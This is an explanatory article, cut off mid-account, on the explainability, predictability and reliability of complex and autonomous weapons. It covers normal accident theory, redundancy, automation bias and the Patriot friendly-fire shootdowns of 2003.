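# Explainability, predictability and reliability of complex weapons systems, and misplaced trust in them

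## What it means for a weapon to be explainable, predictable and reliable

Explainability, predictability and reliability are measures of how well people understand a weapon and how far they can count on it. They have become harder to establish as armed forces put more software into weapons, link weapons to one another, and build parts of them with machine learning, in which a program is fitted to examples instead of having its rules written by hand. In talks in Geneva under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons, governments have argued for more than a decade about weapons that select their own targets. Software that only recommends targets to people now raises many of the same questions. Operators and commanders can also trust a system more or less than its performance warrants.

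Explainability is how far a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced a particular output. Predictability is how far a person can foresee what a system will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. If each missile has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that ten in a row all work is only about 60 per cent. Reliability measured on a dry test range may also not hold in a wet forest.

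Official documents use the words more loosely. In the US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), "reliable" AI has well-defined uses, is tested throughout its life and gives consistent and accurate outputs. This is more like a standard of good practice than a probability. The manual's glossary has no entry for explainability or predictability. The nearest term is "traceable", which covers whether staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and auditors can examine its methods and data.

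### The landmine

A weapon can be reliable and explainable without being predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that also promotes the law of armed conflict, illustrates this in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) with an anti-personnel landmine that goes off whenever something above a set weight presses on it. Such a mine can be highly reliable, and anyone can explain that it went off because something heavy enough stood on it. Yet the soldier who lays it does not know whether it will kill an enemy the next morning or a farmer years later.

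The ICRC therefore distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a weapon works, from a broad sense, knowing what will come of using it. A mine is predictable in the narrow sense, but its effects are almost impossible to predict, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Some much newer weapons are also predictable only in the narrow sense. An anti-radar loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, searches an area until it detects a particular type of radar signal and then dives on the source. Even if it does this every time without fault, the person who launched it does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby.

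A weapon can also have one of these properties and lack another. A gunner may know exactly where a shell will land and what it will do there if it works, yet fire a batch in which many shells fail to explode. A handler can often predict what a trained patrol dog will do without knowing how the dog's brain works. Evidence for one of the three properties is therefore weak evidence for the others, and a claim that a weapon is "proven" or "transparent" does little to show that it has all three.

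*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the requirement that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Predictability can be technical or operational. Technical predictability concerns whether the system performs as it did in tests. Operational predictability concerns whether the commander can foresee its effects at a particular place and time, with particular people present. An engineer can settle much of the technical question from test records, but the operational question also requires knowledge of the terrain, the enemy and the civilians, which those records don't contain.

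Technical predictability is roughly necessary for operational predictability, since a commander can hardly forecast the effects of a machine that behaves differently in use than it did in testing. But it is nowhere near sufficient, as the mine shows. Limits on how people use a weapon can provide some of the missing operational predictability. Fencing and guarding a minefield, for example, makes it much easier to foresee who the mines will harm, without changing the mines themselves. A 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live, but most states then decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines. A 1907 convention had already required some kinds of sea mine to become harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them.

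Operational predictability therefore depends on the weapon and on where, when and for what task it is used. A gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is easier to predict on a warship in empty ocean than on the same ship beside an airline route. Greater complexity in the machine or its surroundings tends to make prediction harder.

### Rules and learned models

Most autonomous weapons in service when the ICRC wrote in 2019 ran on fairly simple hand-written rules. In an air-defence system, for example, a sensor detects an incoming object, and the software fires if the object's speed and path fall within ranges set by a programmer. Anyone with access to the code can see the conditions for firing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for US government test teams, treats this kind of hand-written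 AI as "just software" that poses only the usual difficulties of software testing.

In machine learning, a program learns from examples. To build one that tells tanks from lorries, developers collect and label thousands of pictures. The program guesses what each picture shows, and a training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. After enough rounds the program sorts the pictures well, though nobody has written down what a tank looks like and no single number stands for "has a turret". According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, models that interpret images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, and traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components.

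A full list of a program's parameters would accurately explain why it classified a lorry as a tank, but nobody could use it. Engineers can instead explain the program with a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate its outputs. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) points out that these simpler models are approximations and may capture only a snapshot of what happens inside the original. A person who reads one can therefore come away with a clear but incorrect explanation of the original program's output.

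A weapon can be unpredictable whether it follows fixed rules or uses a learned model. The ICRC notes that rule-based software gives a foreseeable output for a given input, but the consequences of that output still depend on the world. This applies even to a mine, which follows a very simple rule. Learned models are not necessarily erratic. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, and an image recogniser that is no longer being trained will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time. However, the user cannot tell by inspecting the recogniser what it will do with a new picture.

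Some systems keep learning in use, and weapons that do so are a much harder case because they change after they are tested. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubt that such a weapon could ever pass the testing that armed forces require. They therefore warn that anyone who makes continued learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon has decided in advance that nobody can control one.

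### Who selects the target, and who can stop the attack

The US government, the ICRC and many campaigners broadly agree that an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not be sophisticated. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines fit the definition, as do missile-interception systems that have existed for decades. Some governments have preferred a stricter definition. British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A later British document softened the definition.

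A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to people, who make the formal decision. On paper, that human decision clearly separates it from an autonomous weapon. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left it to a person to authorise or start the attack. In practice, software influences people's decisions to varying degrees. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that some AI recommends nothing and only merges sensor data into a picture of the battlefield. A commander who acts on that picture still relies on the software to determine what it includes and omits.

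Weapons also differ in the human's role in each attack. A human who must approve each attack is usually said to be "in the loop", while one who can only stop an attack the machine would otherwise carry out is "on the loop". If the person does nothing, through doubt, distraction or lack of time, the first kind of weapon does not attack, but the second does. The US definition counts the second kind as autonomous, even though an operator can stop it.

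The ICRC argues that a veto is useful only if the supervisor continuously understands the situation, has enough time to act, and has a working means of intervening, such as a radio link. These conditions are hard to meet when a weapon reacts in seconds. Stopping an automated system can also be dangerous. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without knowing the state of the aircraft, for example, may crash it. An approver is better placed, but only if they can check something. A person who sees a target on a screen, has a few seconds to decide and has no other source of information adds little beyond formal approval of the machine's output.

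There is still no agreement on how much human involvement is enough. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would go further and speak of human command. They think "control" implies managing each movement of a machine, whereas commanders already work by stating an intent, setting limits and leaving subordinates to act. The comparison depends heavily on trust, because commanders delegate to people whose competence they have had a chance to judge. Somebody has to provide an equivalent basis for trusting a machine.

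### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, an officer might approve a strike because the software marked a building, without looking at other evidence, or a radar operator might overlook a real threat because no alarm sounded. The second kind of error is easier to forget because nothing on the screen was false.

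*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal 2021), a study of how US forces work with intelligent machines, defines trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its set tasks. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the circumstances at hand, so simply lowering trust is not enough to correct misplaced trust. Suppose a target recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time in open desert by day and 60 per cent of the time among buildings in rain. An operator who trusts it equally in both places has the wrong level of trust in at least one of them, even if that level is right on average.

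People also have some level of trust in a machine before they see it work. In a global survey that Konaev and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Two allied headquarters could treat the same output from the same system quite differently.

Over-trust leads people to rely on a system beyond its abilities, and under-trust leads them to leave a good one unused. Konaev and colleagues describe the harm from under-trust as lost time and efficiency, but in some settings people may die. A ship's crew may be killed if it dismisses a correct missile warning because the system has given false alarms before. An army that leaves a more accurate weapon in storage may kill civilians with a cruder one. Such deaths would be harder to trace than a wrongful attack, since records seldom show what an unused system would have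 done. The Department of Defense now lists calibrated trust among the things its testers should examine. Testers need to know how well a system performs before they can judge whether people trust it the right amount.

### Foreseeing an attack's effects as a legal duty

These engineering properties matter under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, because attackers cannot meet their duties of distinction and precaution without some forecast of what an attack will do. The duty of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It rules out indiscriminate attacks, which include any attack with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose means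 that minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive.

The user of an ordinary weapon has to forecast its effects on one target at one time. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon has to forecast, when activating it, the effects of every strike it might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active. This is manageable for some targets. For example, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. But a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, even if it is perfectly reliable at recognising trucks.

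That analysis does not cover decision-support systems, because a person chooses each target. That person then has the duty to verify the target when choosing it, and automation bias undermines this check.

The law is least settled on explainability. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing", and it wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already contains. A draft UN clause on the same properties is in dispute. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary on legal questions about military AI, opens with the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating at all if nobody can explain its outcome.

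It arguably can, because the duties concern effects, and a user might foresee the effects of a thoroughly tested weapon in a narrow role without knowing how it works inside, as the dog's handler does. But tests cover only the conditions that testers thought to try, and in war an enemy works to change the conditions. A user who does not know why a weapon succeeded has little basis for expecting it to succeed somewhere new. On this view, an explanation matters to the attacker mainly because it helps predict the weapon's effects, and the need for it grows as the conditions of use differ more from those of the tests.

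## Why greater complexity tends to weaken all three

A system's complexity is the number of its parts, their possible states and their interactions. The system includes its operators and any other systems that exchange data with it, so a missile battery becomes more complex when an army links it to a second radar, even if nobody alters the battery itself. Added complexity tends to make a weapon less reliable, less predictable and harder to explain, partly for simple arithmetical reasons. Other factors must matter too, because airliners have become both much more complex and much safer since the first jets.

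### Parts, interactions and combinations

Parts are in series when the system works only if all of them work. If they fail independently, the system's chance of working is the product of the parts' chances. Ten parts that each work 99.9 per cent of the time make a system that works about 99 per cent of the time, while a system of 1,000 such parts works about 37 per cent of the time. For the larger system to work 99 per cent of the time, each part could fail only about once in 100,000 uses, instead of once in 1,000.

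Programmers make mistakes, and longer programs contain more of them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain at least 2,000 errors and perhaps 10,000. Most of these may never matter in flight, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

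The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. In a well-designed machine, the parts in most pairs don't affect each other, but engineers have to establish this, and sometimes they get it wrong. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells how a fault in an airliner's coffee maker spread to unrelated systems. The crew could not dump fuel and had to land at night, 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps, reverse thrust or anti-skid braking. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

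Complexity makes a weapon less predictable mainly because conditions can combine in so many ways. Suppose that thirty conditions in and around a weapon can each be true or false, such as whether the data link works, a second radar is transmitting, or a friendly aircraft is in range. They can combine in about a billion ways, and testing one combination every second would take 34 years. With ten more conditions, it would take about 35,000 years. Testers therefore try a sample and assume that certain differences don't matter. Scharre reports that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. No test had revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

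Scharre thinks it is misleading to call complex systems simply unpredictable, because they may behave as expected in nearly all conditions. But their users don't know exactly which conditions those are, so they can't avoid the cases in which the systems will fail.

### Normal accidents

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow developed this theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It applies to systems that combine two properties. Their interactions are complex, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part rapidly affects others and leaves little slack for stopping the problem. A large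 university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

The Three Mile Island accident began with a leaky seal. As Scharre retells it, moisture from the leak got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their circuit closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

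None of these faults was unusual, and investigators could later explain each step. But the operators needed an explanation at the time, and in a tightly coupled system people may have only seconds to act on one.

Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review* about software and military accidents, explains that tight coupling calls for central control because small mishaps spread fast, while complex faults call for decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment. Perrow doubted that any organisation could fully manage both, which left society to either live with the risk of the most dangerous of these systems, redesign them radically or shut them down.

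By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are built into the system, and they may still be rare. An accident can be inevitable in the long run but unlikely within a century. If a system has a fixed 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, the chance over a century is about 1 per cent. A defence ministry would have good reason to buy the second system and refuse the first, even though both would eventually have an accident. The theory does not give the rate, and Scharre notes that designers often can't estimate it accurately either.

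### Weapons that fail together

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons by asking how much damage a weapon that goes wrong could do before someone stops it. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has already chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both used the same seeker and it mistook civilian radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target, though it could still hit only one. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire them could keep attacking until it ran out.

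The danger grows when an army has many copies of the same system, because a flaw in one copy is in all of them, whereas people err in different ways and at different times. If 1,000 soldiers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misidentifying a target on a given day, on average one of them errs each day. If 1,000 drones run the same software, and conditions trigger a shared flaw on one day in 1,000, each drone is as reliable as each soldier, but the drones all err on the same day. An army that had planned for about one mistake a day could have its whole fleet attack its own troops at once.

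A person who must approve each attack won't necessarily prevent the first error but can stop it from being repeated. People were involved when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and Scharre believes they prevented many more such errors. This protection works only if people notice that something is wrong. If a thousand officers use the same targeting software and approve whatever it recommends, a flaw in the software can get past all of them at once.

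In war, a weapon also interacts with the enemy's machines. Scharre compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. US regulators found that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and that high-speed trading programs reacted to the sales and drove prices down further. Other researchers dispute that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but according to most analyses the trading programs at least made the fall worse.

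No firm could have tested for this, because competitors keep their programs secret. Armies also keep theirs secret, and they try to deceive each other's systems. If each side's weapon has thirty on-off conditions, testing every combination of the sixty at one per second would take about 37 billion years, and neither side knows the other's conditions. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices drop too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides in a battle.

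### What machine learning adds

Engineers can at least compare a program of hand-written rules with its written specification and test values on either side of each limit in the specification. A learned recogniser has only labelled examples in place of a specification, and these don't define the correct output for other pictures. Testers can count how often the recogniser agrees with the labels, but they can't check its behaviour rule by rule.

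Updates are also harder to test in a trained model than in ordinary code. When engineers correct a line of code, they can often work out which other parts depend on it and retest those, but retraining can shift millions of parameters at once, including some that affect pictures the old version classified correctly. A retrained model is in effect a new system, so test results from the old version are only a rough guide to it. Browne and Bailey (2025) warn in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a model that was ready when an armed force deployed it can become "un-ready" later.

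The US Department of Defense has long graded new technology on a nine-step readiness scale that suits hardware better than AI. Browne and Bailey argue that a model could reach step seven, where a prototype is demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add separate checks on the data, the users' training and oversight after deployment. They accept that these checks might take thousands of simulated missions and would still leave some dangers undiscovered.

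One popular remedy is to add sensors, because an enemy who can fool a camera may not be able to fool a radar as well. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), an essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, treats the benefit as an open question. More sensors complicate the enemy's task, but every new input is also something the enemy can manipulate, and the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs. Training a model against particular faults has narrow effects. A model that has learned to cope with one kind of image distortion may perform as well as people on that kind but no better than before on any other.

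More complex software can still be the safer choice. A pressure-triggered mine can't tell a soldier from a child. A mine that also checked for engine noise and a vehicle's magnetic field would have more ways to fail, but it would spare most of the people on foot whom the simpler mine kills. Scharre also acknowledges that simple automated systems are brittle and that more sophisticated ones can handle a wider range of situations.

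### Redundancy and common causes

The calculation for parts in series assumes that the system fails if any part fails. Engineers can avoid this dependence on every part through redundancy, the use of spare units that can do the work of failed ones. Suppose a task needs only one of three units, each works 99 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. All three then fail together only once in a million uses, so the two extra units raise reliability from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent.

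The calculation holds only if the three copies fail independently. If a design flaw common to all three causes their failures, they fail together and are no more reliable than a single unit, at 99 per cent. Even if only one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables all three, the system fails about once in 1,000 uses, a thousand times the rate given by the simple calculation.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several cases in which supposedly separate units failed together. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, the guidance computer shut down because a number was too large for its software to handle. The backup ran identical software and shut down within milliseconds of it, and the rocket broke up. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them and landed safely. Before this incident,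 the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs of one as an instrument fault.

In November 1961, Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, lost its telephone and telegraph links to air-defence headquarters, and bomber crews across the country started their engines. The links were supposedly independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

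Redundancy also adds complexity. A mechanism has to detect that a unit has failed and switch to another, and that mechanism can fail too. A backup for it would need yet another mechanism to choose between the two, so designers end up relying on a device that has no backup. Safety equipment can also start an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

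Redundancy is harder to use in weapons because a weapon can fail both by not firing when it should and by firing when it shouldn't. Suppose each of three independent sensors misses 1 per cent of real missiles and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless aircraft. If any one sensor can trigger a launch, the system misses only one missile in a million but fires at about 3 per cent of harmless aircraft. If all three must agree, it fires at only one harmless aircraft in a million but misses about 3 per cent of missiles. If at least two must agree, both error rates are about 0.03 per cent. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed this kind of majority vote in 1956 for building dependable computers from unreliable parts. It is a good compromise for a weapon too, provided that fog, jamming or a shared software fault doesn't mislead two sensors at once.

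### How airliners became safer

Complex machines can be extremely reliable. A modern airliner has over a million parts, hundreds of miles of wiring and dozens of computer systems, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since the 1960s. It is less clear that weapons makers can achieve the same reliability. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that laboratory tests and redundancy calculations cannot explain airliners' reliability. Critical subsystems are commonly required to average at least a billion hours between failures. To demonstrate this directly, a test unit would have to run without fault for more than 114,000 years. Testers can run many units in parallel, but not enough to make the time practicable.

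In Downer's account, the aviation industry relies mainly on experience in service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and build many nearly identical aircraft, so they can find faults and keep what has worked in each new model. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to provide such a record. Even in aviation, the record needs constant maintenance. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found it ominous that such a simple and preventable error of manufacture or maintenance could endanger a flight.

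Many complex weapons are like reactors and unlike airliners in that there is little operating experience from which to judge their reliability. An air force may own thousands of missiles of one type but fire only a few dozen in combat, against an enemy who changes tactics. Exercises supply only part of the missing experience. Even a long record of use, such as that of infantry rifles, can mislead. Downer notes that when US troops took their rifles to Vietnam, the humid climate and changes in discipline undermined much of the earlier reliability data.

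### High-reliability organisations

Another objection to Perrow is that a well-designed organisation can make up for people's failings. This is the central claim of high-reliability theory, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, by Roberts, a founder of the Berkeley group, recounts how it began in the mid-1980s to study organisations that ran hazardous operations with few accidents. Its cases included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of the field, the leaders of such an organisation put safety first, and its staff train continuously and study near misses as well as accidents. The organisation also lets those closest to a danger act without waiting for orders. This partly answers the dilemma about central and local control, since authority can move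 to the front line when trouble starts.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the Berkeley cases refute Perrow, because the organisations were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors that barely interact, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft in bad weather. The Berkeley researchers wrote that the staff had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Few crews could claim such knowledge of a weapon with a newly trained neural network, and in wartime they often can't postpone the mission.

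But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy that *Normal Accidents* considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or cut the links through which faults spread, and these methods often make a system less complex. They can also limit the harm from accidents they did not foresee, just as lifeboats can save people whatever the cause of a sinking.

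The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for normal accident theory, because the organisation in charge of these weapons should have been as able as any to run a complex, tightly coupled system safely. It had plenty of money and disciplined, highly trained staff, and everyone involved had a very strong reason to avoid an accidental war.

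Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, signalling that war might have begun. Pilots rushed to their aircraft, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated a missile attack, and they reported a real attack.

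Some precautions were themselves dangerous. During the false alarm of 1961, a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, confirmed by radio that nobody had attacked the station. In January 1968, another bomber patrolling there to provide the same check crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the station, commanders might have lost contact and mistaken the accident for an attack.

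In a conference summary, *Limits of safety*, Sagan traces the problem to three causes. Redundant safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which one event disables several devices. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. People within the organisation also protect their own interests, which hinders learning from accidents. Safeguards can also make people careless. In August 2007 a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana while its pilots thought the weapons were conventional. Sagan explains in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would.

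This evidence favours normal accident theory but doesn't settle the matter. No accidental nuclear war has happened, and B-52s flew about 20 million miles on alert around the time of the Cuban crisis without a reported accident. A defender of high-reliability theory can count each close call as an error that the organisation caught. Sagan attributes the escapes largely to individual common sense, Soviet restraint and luck. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how many close calls a safe system should have, which neither theory specifies.

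### The price of offsetting complexity

Some failures of complex weapons have simpler causes than either theory suggests. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost timing precision when it ran for long periods without a restart. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long. The article attributes the failure to a development process in which soldiers try the software only at the end, when it is too late to change much. It recommends revising the software often and involving users from the start.

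The advice to update software often is hard to reconcile with how airliners became safe. Frequent updates correct known faults sooner, but no version stays in service long enough to build up much of a track record. Machine learning makes this conflict worse because each retrained model needs new tests. Freezing a weapon's software doesn't solve the problem if the enemy keeps adapting to it.

Complexity tends to weaken all three properties, but engineers and organisations can offset this with effort, sometimes a great deal of it. Scharre notes that NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code, but through a process too laborious for programs with millions of lines. The shuttle as a whole was still far from safe. Dulac and colleagues report that it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its 4,000 or so most critical components, and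 two shuttles broke up in flight, killing their crews.

The easiest remedy is often to limit the weapon to searching a smaller area for a shorter time, attacking fewer kinds of target, and connecting to fewer other systems. Each limit reduces the number of combinations of conditions that testers have to cover. Commanders may resist, since the wider search and extra links are often why they wanted the weapon.

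## Automated air defence: Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence was one of the first tasks in which armed forces let computers select targets, because an incoming missile can leave people only seconds to react. Crews using two American systems, the navy's Aegis and the army's Patriot, have fired on aircraft they had misidentified. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after their crews accepted a computer's mistaken report that the aircraft were missiles.

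### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery consists of missile launchers, a radar and a control station with two operators. The radar tracks each object in the air, and the computer calculates its height, speed and path. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computer uses these figures to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones and to distinguish types of missile. The operators see the classification as an icon on a screen. One icon represents a tactical ballistic missile, which follows an arc down to its target, and another represents an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

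The battery also sends aircraft a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft carries a transponder that should reply automatically with the right code. A missing reply doesn't prove that the target is a missile, because an aircraft with a broken transponder can't reply either.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator has few chances to influence the process. An operator can still abort a missile in flight.

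An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have fired only in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where a computer is much more likely to misclassify something. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

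That changed in the Gulf War of 1991. By then, engineers had adapted Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft weapon, to intercept ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to manage each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and after the war the army had great confidence in it.

Much of that confidence came from the army's mistaken initial claim that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a congressional study found good evidence for at most four interceptions, and the army eventually cut its own claim to 24. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the army kept using it and reduced its crews' training and experience.

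### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down the second one. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

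The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but these covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of an IFF reply also counted towards the classification. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

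All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because it was largely cut off. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concludes that the battery relied on a single means of identification, which failed.

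The missing reply had helped to produce the missile symbol, so it did little to confirm that the symbol was right. The crew may have felt, however, that they had two separate pieces of evidence.

The RAF board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. With a minute, they might have been able to call the neighbouring battery. The board also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, disciplined nobody. It found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in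 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a US Army report that Patriot units across the theatre saw "spurious" ballistic missiles on their screens. The computers usually corrected these errors on their own, but not always. A reporter with one unit recalled a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into the command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot.

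The same unit's radar then locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf, on 24 March according to the Los Angeles Times or 25 March according to CBS News. The pilot thought the signal came from an enemy missile site and fired first, with an anti-radiation missile, which disabled the battery but hurt nobody.

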